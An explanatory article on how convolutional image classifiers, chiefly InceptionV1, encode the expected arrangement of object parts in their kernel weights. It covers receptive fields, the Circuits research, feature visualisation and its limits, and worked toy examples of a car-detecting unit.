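# How convolutional networks encode the arrangement of object parts in their weights

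## Convolutional networks and the question of how parts make an object

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly for images. As an image classifier, it takes in the pixels of a photograph and produces a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "sports car" or "Siberian husky". It computes these scores through a series of layers. Units in the early layers tend to respond to edges and curves. In later layers, some units respond to parts of objects, such as wheels, and some to whole objects, such as cars. A car detector gets its input from the layer before it, which contains the part detectors, but it is not obvious whether its output depends on the wheels being below the windows or only on wheels and windows both being present.

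In nearly every photograph of a car, the wheels are below the windows, so a network that ignored arrangement could still label most of those photographs correctly. Correct labels therefore do not show whether a network uses arrangement, and researchers still dispute how much, if at all, trained networks do. But the network's weights can be inspected directly. A convolutional layer has a separate weight for each relative position of part and whole, so if training has produced an expected arrangement, we can look for it in those weights.

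### The arithmetic of a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids, called *channels*, and produces another stack. The image's channels hold its red, green and blue values. In later layers, each channel records how strongly one detector responded at each position, and the number at each position is called an *activation*. A *unit*, or neuron, means one whole output channel. For instance, a wheel unit produces a coarse map of the image with high values near wheels.

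What connects a unit to one of its input channels is a *kernel*, a small grid of weights, often 3×3 or 5×5, with one weight for each relative position. To find the unit's activation at position (x, y), the layer centres every kernel on that position in its own input channel, multiplies each weight by the activation it lands on, and adds up the products over all the channels. It then adds a constant, the *bias*, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In symbols:

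$$a(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{(i,j)} K_c(i, j)\, h_c(x+i,\; y+j)\Big)$$

Here h_c is the map of activations in input channel c, K_c is the kernel for that channel, and b is the bias. The offset i counts columns to the right and j counts rows downwards, so in a 3×3 kernel both run from −1 to 1. Unlike the convolution in mathematics textbooks, this formula does not flip the kernel before multiplying, and neither does deep-learning software. The top row of the kernel (j = −1) therefore multiplies activations above the position in question, and the layout of a printed kernel matches the layout of the activations it multiplies.

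The layer uses the same kernels and the same bias at every position. Because of this *weight sharing*, shifting a car one grid cell to the right shifts the activation it produces one cell to the right, apart from effects at the image's border. A kernel can therefore encode that wheels belong below the position where the car unit is being evaluated, but not that they belong at the bottom of the photograph.

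Suppose a car unit has two input channels, one for windows and one for wheels, with 3×3 kernels, a weight of 1 everywhere in both kernels, and a bias of −1. Suppose also that each part that is present gives a single activation of 1. A window above the centre and a wheel below it then contribute 1 each, so after the bias the car unit's activation is 1. Swapping the two parts gives the same activation, and either part alone gives 0. The unit is therefore active only when both parts are present, but its activation doesn't depend on how they are arranged.

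If the window kernel instead has weights of 1 in its top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row, and the wheel kernel has the reverse, the upright arrangement still produces 1 and a single part still produces 0. The upside-down arrangement produces −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Both versions would pass a test on ordinary photographs of cars, but the difference is clear from their weights.

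A real layer has many channels. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a two-dimensional grid, the kernel, which can be printed as a picture.

### InceptionV1

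Much of the detailed work on kernels between hidden layers concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Their entry, an ensemble of seven such networks, won the classification contest. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 6.67% of images, compared with 10.07% for a single network given one crop of each image.

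The network takes a 224×224-pixel image. Three ordinary convolutional layers come first, which the interpretability literature calls conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine larger modules follow, named mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Each module sends its input down four parallel branches and stacks the results. Three branches use 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels respectively, and the fourth takes local maxima and then applies 1×1 kernels. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that some groups of correlated features would sit at a single location while others would spread over larger patches, so each module should have several kernel sizes.

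Of the 512 units in mixed4c, only the 256 with 3×3 kernels and the 64 with 5×5 kernels can favour a part in one relative position over the same part in another. The 128 units in the 1×1 branch and the 64 in the pooling branch cannot, because they have only one weight per input channel. The larger kernels multiply mixtures of part detectors from the previous module, because each of their branches begins with a *bottleneck*, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels to save computation. In mixed4c, 512 channels become 128 before the 3×3 kernels and 24 before the 5×5 kernels.

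Between groups of layers, the network shrinks its grids by *max pooling*, which keeps the largest activation in each 3×3 neighbourhood and moves two cells at a time. After four such steps and a first convolution that also moves two pixels at a time, the grid is 7×7. A final *average pooling* reduces each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b to its mean, and the classifier receives only those means, without the positions of the activations. The arrangement of parts can therefore affect the category only if some earlier unit has already turned it into a higher or lower activation.

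The grids shrink in later layers, so a step from one kernel weight to the next covers more of the image. The step sizes below follow from the grid sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list.

| Layers | Grid under the kernels | Kernel sizes | Image pixels per kernel step | Receptive field by the widest path, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 224×224 | 7×7 | 1 | 7 |
| conv2d1, conv2d2 | 56×56 | 1×1, then 3×3 | 4 | 11, 19 |
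| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28×28 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 8 | 59, 91 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14×14 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 16 | 171, 235, 299, 363, 427 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7×7 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 32 | 587, 715 |

A 5×5 kernel in mixed4c thus covers positions up to 32 pixels from its centre in each direction. Its first and last columns are 64 pixels apart, a little over a quarter of the image's width.

### How precisely a kernel position locates a part

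The last column of the table gives the *receptive field*, the region of the image that can affect an activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of L layers, where layer l has kernel width k_l and moves s_l cells at a time:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer widens a unit's receptive field by its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the total downsampling factor of the layers before it. Along the 5×5 branches, a unit in mixed4b has a receptive field 235 pixels wide, which is wider than the image.

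Wide receptive fields complicate the idea of a kernel as a map of an object's parts. Neighbouring weights in a mixed4c kernel multiply activations whose receptive fields are 235 pixels wide and only 16 pixels apart, so the fields share about 93% of their width. A wheel unit with a field this wide could in principle fire at the top of a car because of a wheel at the bottom. If it did, a positive weight in the lower row of the kernel would be weak evidence of where the wheel was.

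There is some reason to expect better than that. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an activation changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the field have many paths through the layers to the unit and pixels at the edge have very few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve. For n layers of equal weights with kernels of width k, the standard deviation of that curve is

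$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

which grows with the square root of depth, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to depth. Twenty 3×3 layers have a field 41 pixels wide but a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so most of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels or so.

Training widens the effective receptive field, but it still covers only part of the full receptive field. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, while the full field was 505 pixels wide. They suggest that deep layers may keep more information about position than people had assumed. Their figures do not carry over directly to InceptionV1, because their experiments used other architectures and the mathematics is cleanest for networks without ReLU. Finding out whether a given wheel unit peaks at the wheel requires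 checking that unit.

### Part layouts by design and by training

The idea that an object is a set of parts in a certain arrangement is much older than InceptionV1. Pictorial structures, an approach from the 1970s, described an object as a set of part templates joined by imaginary springs, and a candidate match scored worse the more it stretched the springs. Deformable part models kept this principle, giving each part a filter that scores its appearance and an anchor that marks its expected place relative to the whole object. A detection's score is the sum of the filter responses minus penalties that grow as the parts move away from their anchors. Training could set the filters and the penalties, but people decided that the model would have parts, anchors and penalties.

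*Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) rewrote each step of the procedure that finds the best placement of a deformable part model's parts as a network layer, in some cases a new kind of layer. When the older hand-designed image features were also replaced with learned ones, the result clearly outperformed the earlier part models on a standard detection benchmark. The conversion shows that layers of roughly this sort can express a part layout, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one.

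Some later designers continued to build parts into their models. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) describes a detector that represents each candidate region by several parts and explicitly optimises their positions, although its training data has no part labels. InceptionV1 has no built-in parts. Its designers chose kernel sizes and channel counts, and the training labels named only categories, so any wheel detector in it, and any stronger response to wheels below windows, was learned in training.

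The Circuits project, published from 2020 as a series of short articles in the online machine-learning journal Distill, set out to look for structure of this kind. The plan was to study every unit in InceptionV1 and its connections, on the view that around 10,000 units was a lot but manageable for a group.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) supplied the project's vocabulary. Formally, a *feature* is a function that assigns one number to each input. In practice, it is the activation of a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer, and it is meaningful if it tracks a property of the image that can be described in words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, each connection is a whole kernel, so a circuit diagram shows both whether and where one feature affects another.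 Olah and colleagues called their general claims about features and circuits deliberately speculative.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" notes that a network could easily detect dog heads by responding to "a jumble" of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of their arrangement. The weights it examines instead form separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. It also describes a car unit in mixed4c whose kernels respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

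Reading weights in this way was unusual. Researchers had often printed the kernels of a network's first layer, which make sense as small pictures because they connect to red, green and blue. Voss and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. A hidden kernel is a grid of numbers connecting two channels, and it can be interpreted only by someone who knows what both channels detect. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore described studying the neurons first and then the weights, and reported that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well.

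One of his examples was unit 409 of mixed4b, which fires for pictures of dog heads. He asked how anyone could know it was not just a snout detector with a large receptive field. The pictures would look much the same either way, because a window wide enough to hold the snout would usually hold the rest of the head too. But if the unit detected only snouts, a kernel that appeared to encode a head above a neck would actually encode a snout above a neck.

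## Establishing what the part and whole-object detectors respond to

Researchers cannot easily tell from photographs alone whether mixed4b 409 detects dog heads or only snouts, so they also test units on images they make themselves. They draw some of these images, which lets them change one property at a time. They use the network to compute others, called *feature visualisations*, by searching for an image that makes the unit fire as strongly as possible.

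### Computing an image that excites a unit

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the search as an optimisation problem, which is to find the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} f(x)$$

where f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the image x. During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The search usually starts from random noise. It runs the image through the network and computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on the activation. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

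$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here η is the step size, and the update repeats for a set number of steps. This procedure, called gradient ascent, climbs to a nearby peak of f, which may not be the highest.

A unit has an activation at every position in its map, so f can be defined as the activation at a single position or of the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article on InceptionV1, used the whole channel for most of its images. With a wheel detector, this f is higher when a wheel appears anywhere in the picture, and higher still when there are several. A single position is more informative for studying layout, because the image then shows what should surround one fixed point.

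Gradient ascent on its own gives poor pictures. The image fills with noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Part of the cause seems to be that pooling, and convolutions that move several cells at a time, put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. The 2017 article sorts the remedies into three families:

- A frequency penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. This removes noise but also weakens genuine edges.
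- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up.
- A learned prior restricts the search to images that resemble real data, for instance those that a separate image generator can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

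Many implementations also run the search on the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. This changes which peak of f the search reaches, but doesn't move the peaks themselves.

The choice of remedy strongly affects the layout in the pictures. A generator trained on photographs would tend to put the wheels under the car even if the unit responded equally well to wheels on the roof. Weaker constraints avoid this problem but produce stranger pictures.

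A single image also shows only one way to excite a unit. For mixed4a 143, simple optimisation produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then optimised several images together, with a *diversity term* that penalised similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture, and photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Someone who relied on the first image would have misinterpreted the unit's outgoing kernels as connections from a head detector.

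The diversity term has a limitation of its own. It compares images by their Gram matrices, whose entries are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\,h_j(x,y)$$

where h_i and h_j are the activation maps of two channels in a layer. The sum runs over all positions, so moving a part to another place barely changes the matrix. The term therefore encourages images with different ingredients and does little to encourage different arrangements of the same ingredients.

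### Photographs, drawings and rotations

*Dataset examples* are the simplest check on a computed image. A researcher runs the network on many photographs, records the unit's activation for each crop, and looks at crops from across the range of activations. Looking only at the strongest activations can mislead, because they are rare and a second kind of stimulus may excite the unit only moderately. Pre-ReLU values are also useful because they distinguish an image that almost made the unit fire from one that strongly inhibited it.

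Photographs can reveal that a unit responds to a second kind of stimulus, and they show what the unit does in normal use. But it is hard to separate things that occur together in photographs, because an activation is a single number for a whole crop and doesn't identify which part of the crop caused it.

*Synthetic stimuli* break those correlations, because a drawing of a curve contains only what its maker put there. But a set of drawings can test only the hypotheses its maker thought of, and a drawing may be unlike anything in the training data. Dogs are also much harder to draw than curves. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but they concede that several of their tests take a lot of effort for units this abstract.

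A *tuning curve* plots a unit's activation against one property of the stimulus. For orientation, a researcher rotates an image in small steps and records the activation at each step. If one unit's response weakens as another's grows, the two probably detect rotated versions of the same thing. Rotation is less helpful for testing how a unit responds to the arrangement of parts. Turning a photograph of a car upside down puts the wheels above the windows, but it also inverts each wheel and window. If a car detector then responds more weakly, the cause could be the new arrangement or part detectors that respond poorly to inverted parts.

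### The curve detector mixed3b 379

The Circuits team applied all of these methods to curve detectors and studied unit 379 of mixed3b most closely. It is one of ten units that each respond to curves in a different orientation. Curves are far simpler than wheels, so the study gives some idea of how well a unit can be understood at best.

The unit's average pre-ReLU value across the dataset is about −200, and the unit fires in about 11% of cases. Activations become exponentially rarer as their strength increases. Crops that excite the unit strongly contain curves in its preferred orientation. Weakly positive crops contain curves that are too flat, interrupted or slightly rotated. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

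To quantify this, one member of the team labelled over 800 images by hand as curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, or opposing curve, without seeing the activations. The sample contained equal numbers of images from each band of activation, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but he saw no curve in many of the images that weakly activated the unit.

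How much those weak responses matter depends on how one counts. By frequency, they swamp everything else. The team preferred to weight each activation by its size, as in the expected value

$$E[a] = \int a\,p(a)\,da$$

where p(a) is the density of activation a across the dataset. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the total. The team put the rest down to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They had some support for this, since a closer look at many of the "unrelated" images brought out faint curves. That closer look relied on the network's own earlier detectors, however, so it is not an independent check on the labels. The evidence fits a curve detector well but leaves room for a weak secondary response.

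Drawn curves gave the clearest results. The best of them raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and filling made little difference, and the unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii. The team also tested whether the unit responds to any shape containing an edge in the right orientation. Sharp angles did excite it when one arm lined up with the preferred curve, but each step in rounding the corner raised the response further.

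In the same drawings, barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature moved the unit's activation by several standard deviations. A researcher who compared one drawing of a normal car with one of a rearranged car could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the arrangement, so the comparison needs many versions of each.

Even careful study can leave it unclear what a unit detects. In the next module, unit 406 of mixed4a looks like an upward-facing curve detector that also responds at two unexplained angles. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team considered it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

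### Attribution as activation times weight

The faint curves in those "unrelated" images came to light through *attribution*, which divides a unit's activation among its inputs. Many methods of attribution exist, and for a single layer the calculation is simple. Each input channel contributes one product of kernel weight and activation at each relative position:

$$A_c(i,j) = K_c(i,j)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

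The toy car unit's kernels have positive weights for windows above and wheels below. The window and the wheel each contribute 1 when the car is upright and −1 when it is upside down. These contributions and the bias add up exactly to the unit's value before the ReLU. In the real network, summing over the units of the previous module is only approximate, because a bottleneck with its own ReLU usually comes in between.

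A list of contributions is hard to read, so the Circuits team optimised an image to excite the input units in proportion to their contributions. The image showed what in the crop had activated unit 379. They also used the absolute values of the contributions, to include the inputs that had inhibited the unit.

Attribution explains one activation for one image, so it covers only weights whose inputs are active in that image. In a photograph of an upright car, the wheel channel is inactive above the centre, so any weight the kernel has for wheels there, positive or negative, is multiplied by zero. Ordinary photographs can therefore show that wheels below the centre contributed to a car unit's activation, but they give almost no information about how the unit responds to wheels in the wrong place.

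### Whether units detect object parts at all

Curve detectors may be a favourable case. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) was the first broad test of whether units respond to nameable parts. It mainly used a version of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers, that had been further trained to locate objects. The test images were labelled with the positions of 105 kinds of part across 16 kinds of object.

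They treated each peak in a unit's activation map as a detection of the part and measured how often it was correct. Several choices made the test easier. A separately fitted correction moved and resized each detection to match the part, a search algorithm picked the best combination of units, and the images were crops of single objects that the network had already seen in training. They counted a part as having emerged if the best combination in the last convolutional layer scored above 30% in average precision, a measure that rewards finding the part and penalises false alarms.

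By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. Large parts did well. A horse's torso scored 72.3%, compared with 6.6% for its ear. Small parts could also do well if they helped to identify the object. Bicycle wheels scored above 60%, car wheels about 39%, and some units responded to both. When the criterion was loosened to finding at least half of a part's instances, regardless of false alarms, 71 parts passed. Many of the network's part detectors therefore respond to much besides the part itself.

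Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then asked people to look at the images that excited each unit most and name what they had in common. For a typical kind of object, only 7% of the units responded systematically to a part. About 10% responded to something else people could name, such as a colour, and most showed no consistent theme. Among the roughly nine units that mattered most for recognising each kind of object, 40% responded to parts. The researchers suggest that this explains why earlier, more casual inspections had found parts so readily.

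These results come from an older network with fewer layers than InceptionV1, but they make the account of InceptionV1's car unit more plausible, since wheels are among the parts most likely to have a detector. Training with part positions was not necessary, and a version of AlexNet trained only on category labels did nearly as well as the version trained on objects' locations. The overall figure is low partly because the search was limited to single units or small groups of them, and a network may spread a feature over many units that also do other things.

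The correction was necessary partly because a unit's response to a part can peak to one side of it. Without the correction, the best single units averaged 6.1% instead of 19.0%, although much of that gap came from receptive fields far larger than the parts. If a wheel unit in InceptionV1 peaks one grid cell above the wheel, every kernel that takes input from it will be off by one row. Checking this requires overlaying the unit's activation map on photographs with known wheel positions.

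A further complication is that activations at a part's location may carry information about the rest of the object. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. They took the internal representation at a bird's head, for example, and trained a linear classifier to predict attributes of the head and of the other parts. If the representation were local, it should predict the head's attributes much better than the representations of other parts do.

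With DINOv3, the right part beat the wrong parts by only 0.019 for birds and 0.036 for faces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The small advantage could partly reflect real correlations, since a bird with a black head may well have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test while blocking the exchange of information between parts in every layer. The advantage rose to 0.070 for birds and 0.266 for faces, so most of the missing specificity came from this exchange. The effect varied in size and was small for one model on birds (0.033 against 0.040).

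They did not test convolutional networks, which mix information over short distances in each layer. By mixed4b, however, a receptive field in InceptionV1 is wider than the image, so similar mixing is possible. The finding also concerns everything a classifier can extract from a whole set of units at one location. A wheel unit could respond only to wheels while other units there carried information about the windows. The finding is still a reason to test part detectors on isolated parts. If a "wheel" unit fires partly because there is a car body above the wheel, a kernel that reads from it receives information about the arrangement before applying any weights of its own.

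### How far to trust an optimised image

Most of the names researchers have given to units in InceptionV1 depend at least partly on feature visualisation. The main argument for this method is that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the unit's activation, whereas a photograph contains plenty that has no effect on the unit. If this is right, people who see optimised images should be good at predicting how a unit behaves.

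Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well optimised images show what a unit responds to by asking people which of two photographs would excite it more. People guided by optimised images were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when guided by photographs that strongly excited the unit.

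Participants could choose correctly in this first task by noticing anything that tends to accompany the feature, so the task did not isolate causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested interventions. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and were asked which copy would excite it more. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers, who served as experts.

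| Reference images | Correct choices by online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, which requires no reference images, was right 63% of the time. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants, so a lack of effort or training probably doesn't explain the small benefit. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size is a crude intervention, and a unit that responds to something small and scattered would be hard to test with it. Even so, optimised images are supposed to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause, and a task designed to reveal this advantage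 did not show it.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, took the criticism further by asking whether feature visualisations reflect a network's normal operation. They first showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguished photographs from the noisy images that arise during optimisation. For a photograph, the circuit passed on the output of the original unit, such as a feather unit. For an image under optimisation, it passed on the output of a different unit, such as a doughnut unit. The modified unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. Applying this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

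Geirhos and colleagues also tested the standard InceptionV1, which nobody has tampered with in this way. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a category's feature visualisation with those produced by photographs. A score of 1 meant that the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant that they were as similar as those for photographs of different categories. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

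They also proved a more general limit. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation, knows both values, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is off by at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for unrestricted functions, or for neural networks in particular, because for every function there is another with the same two extremes on which the rule is off by at least half the range.

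The three results carry different weight as evidence about part detectors. The doughnut example is a warning for auditors who receive a network from someone with a motive to deceive them. The comparison of layers is evidence about an ordinary network, but it covers only the category units in the final layer, so a wheel unit in a middle layer could do better or worse. The theorem concerns the worst case. It establishes that the peak alone cannot rule out behaviour like that of its counterexamples, but it does not show that trained units behave that way.

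The two groups disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Olah and colleagues consider an optimised image together with dataset examples "quite a strong argument", and for curve detectors they add synthetic stimuli, tuning curves and evidence from the weights. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining methods, and advise using feature visualisation to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them. That seems the right use for it here, since for mixed4a 143 a second round of optimisation corrected the first guess, but photographs were needed to check the correction.

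*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to repair the method by optimising an image so that its activations in the earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs that excite the unit, rather than searching for the strongest activation. It also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not end up in the image for a beak detector. The resulting images look more natural than those of earlier methods, and the technique works on newer architectures, including vision transformers.

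However, the new method has much the same weakness with layout as the diversity term. It compares distributions by sorting each channel's activations by size, which discards their positions, so the objective specifies how much wheel and window the image should contain but not directly where to put them. Görgün and colleagues report that every method they tested, including their own, had difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

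### An image of a car with its parts in place

Suppose that optimising an image to excite a car unit produces a clear picture of a car, with windows above and wheels below. This shows that the arrangement excites the unit strongly. To conclude that the unit requires this arrangement, we would also need evidence that other arrangements of the same parts excite it less.

The toy unit with equal weights everywhere responds identically to an upright car and to one with its wheels on the roof. Both images maximise its activation, but a search that produces the upright one doesn't reveal the other. The search might favour the upright car because the window detectors fire more strongly when there is a car door beneath the glass, in which case the arrangement comes from an earlier layer. The arrangement might also come from a learned prior or reference photographs. Dataset examples are unlikely to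 reveal the alternative either, because hardly any photographs show cars with wheels on the roof.

A jumbled feature visualisation does not show that arrangement is irrelevant to a unit, either. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose and whose feature visualisation has an impossible geometry. They still found the visualisation very informative about what the unit detects, and photographs supported their reading. Gradient ascent adds whatever raises the activation, so it can combine a left-facing head and a right-facing head in one image even if each head must be correctly arranged to activate the unit.

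A direct test would be to move the wheels in an image while leaving the windows in place, and check that the wheel detectors respond just as strongly in the new position. The kernels allow much of the same comparison without images, because they contain a weight for the wheel at every position, including positions where wheels never appear in photographs.

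## Reading an expected layout from the signs and positions of weights

A ReLU sets negative activations to zero before the kernel multiplies them, so the sign of each weight determines the direction of its effect. If the weight from a wheel detector to a car unit is positive at the offset directly below the centre, a wheel there raises the car unit's total. If the weight is negative, the wheel lowers the total, and if it is near zero, the wheel barely changes it.

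A misplaced wheel has almost no effect on the car unit if the weight at that position is near zero, but it cancels evidence from other positions if the weight is negative. An absent part contributes nothing under any weight, because the weight multiplies zero. A unit can therefore respond to an absence only with the help of its bias. For example, a unit with a positive bias and a negative weight for wheels fires until a wheel appears.

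Some probability theory gives the signs a more exact meaning. Suppose that each part is either present or absent at each offset, and that parts occur independently of one another once we know whether there is a car at the centre. Let p be the probability of finding a certain part at a certain offset when there is a car, and q the probability when there isn't. The log-odds of a car are then a constant plus a sum of weights, one for each part present, and each weight is

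$$w = \log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

The weight is positive if the part is more common at that offset when there is a car, zero if it is equally common either way, and negative if it is less common. If wheels appear below the centre in 60% of patches with a car and 5% of patches without one, the weight is about 3.35. If wheels appear above the centre in 1% of patches with a car and 5% of patches without one, the weight is about −1.65. This weight can be negative even if the data contains no upside-down cars, because wheels only have to be rarer above the centre in patches with a car than in other patches.

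Training adjusts a unit in a middle layer according to the unit's effect on the final category scores, without calculating these probabilities. Wheels and windows are also far from independent. The formula is therefore only a guide to what a sign probably means, and it becomes less reliable the more the inputs depend on each other.

The sizes of weights need more care than their signs. For any positive number α,

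$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so someone could multiply a wheel unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, divide all of its outgoing weights by 10, and leave every category score unchanged. The printed wheel kernel would shrink to a tenth of its size, but the balance between its top and bottom rows would be the same. Comparing positions within one kernel is therefore safe. Comparing a wheel kernel with a window kernel means something only after each has been multiplied by the typical activation of its input channel. A layout is a matter of positions within kernels, so it survives this ambiguity better than a claim that wheels matter more than windows.

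### A constructed car unit

The following unit has two input channels and a bias of −4:

$$K_{\text{window}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad K_{\text{wheel}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\2&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The window kernel responds most strongly to a window above the centre, especially in the middle column. The wheel kernel responds most strongly to wheels at the two bottom corners. Each part in the table has an activation of 1 unless its row lists another value.

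| Input | From windows | From wheels | Total with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window at top centre, wheels at both bottom corners | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Window at top left, wheels at both bottom corners | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Window at top centre, wheels at bottom left and bottom centre | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The car in the first row, with two more wheels at the top corners | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
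| Upside-down car: window at bottom centre, wheels at both top corners | −1 | −2 | −7 | 0 |
| Wheels alone at both bottom corners | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels alone at both bottom corners, each with an activation of 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The spread of the positive weights determines how far a part can move before the response drops. When a part activates a single cell, it contributes the weight at that cell, so the top row of the window kernel shows how the contribution changes as the window moves sideways. Moving the window one cell to the left or right halves its contribution. The wheel kernel allows less movement, because a wheel that moves one cell inwards contributes nothing. If the wheel kernel's bottom row were (2, 2, 2), the unit would accept wheels at other spacings, but three active wheel cells would then give an activation of 2 without any window.

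Real activation maps are blurrier than this, and the blur adds to the tolerance. Let g(n) be the activation that a part produces n cells away from its own position. In one dimension, a part displaced by d cells contributes

$$C(d) = \sum_i K(i)\,g(i-d)$$

If a window produces 1 in its own cell and 0.5 in the cell on either side, the row (1, 2, 1) gives 3 for a centred window, 2 for a window one cell off and 0.5 for one two cells off. Moving the window one cell off centre therefore lowers the response by a third, instead of the half expected from the weights alone. Reading the kernel by itself makes the unit look more sensitive to position than it is.

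These weights encode the positions of parts relative to one another. If the whole car moves, weight sharing moves the response with it. A car closer to the camera is harder to handle because its parts are farther apart in the image, and a filter can accommodate a range of sizes only if its positive weights are spread over several rows and columns.

The last row of the table shows a limit of such units. If the wheel detector fires strongly enough, wheels alone give a higher activation than the complete car. This happens because the unit adds up evidence and compares the sum with a threshold, so strong evidence for one part can make up for the absence of another. In this example, wheels alone activate the unit when their activation exceeds 1, and a window alone does so above 2. The description "windows above AND wheels below" is therefore right when each part is either absent or has an activation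 of exactly 1, but not in general.

A lower bias would make the unit stricter, but it would also weaken the response to complete cars. With a bias of −5, wheels alone produce an output only if their activation is above 1.25, but the complete car gives only 1, and the car with its window at top left gives 0. A faint car whose parts all have an activation of 0.8 now gives 0 instead of 0.8. No bias makes the unit compute a true AND if activations have no upper limit.

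If all the negative weights were set to zero, the upside-down car would total −4 and the unit would still not activate. Positive weights in the right places and a negative bias are enough to reject it. The negative weights matter when they have positive contributions from other parts to cancel. The car with two extra wheels at the top corners gives 0 with the negative weights and 2 without them. A window at top centre with an activation of 3, combined with wheels at the top corners, gives the same two values. The negative weights thus make it harder for one strong part in the right place to make up for another in the wrong place.

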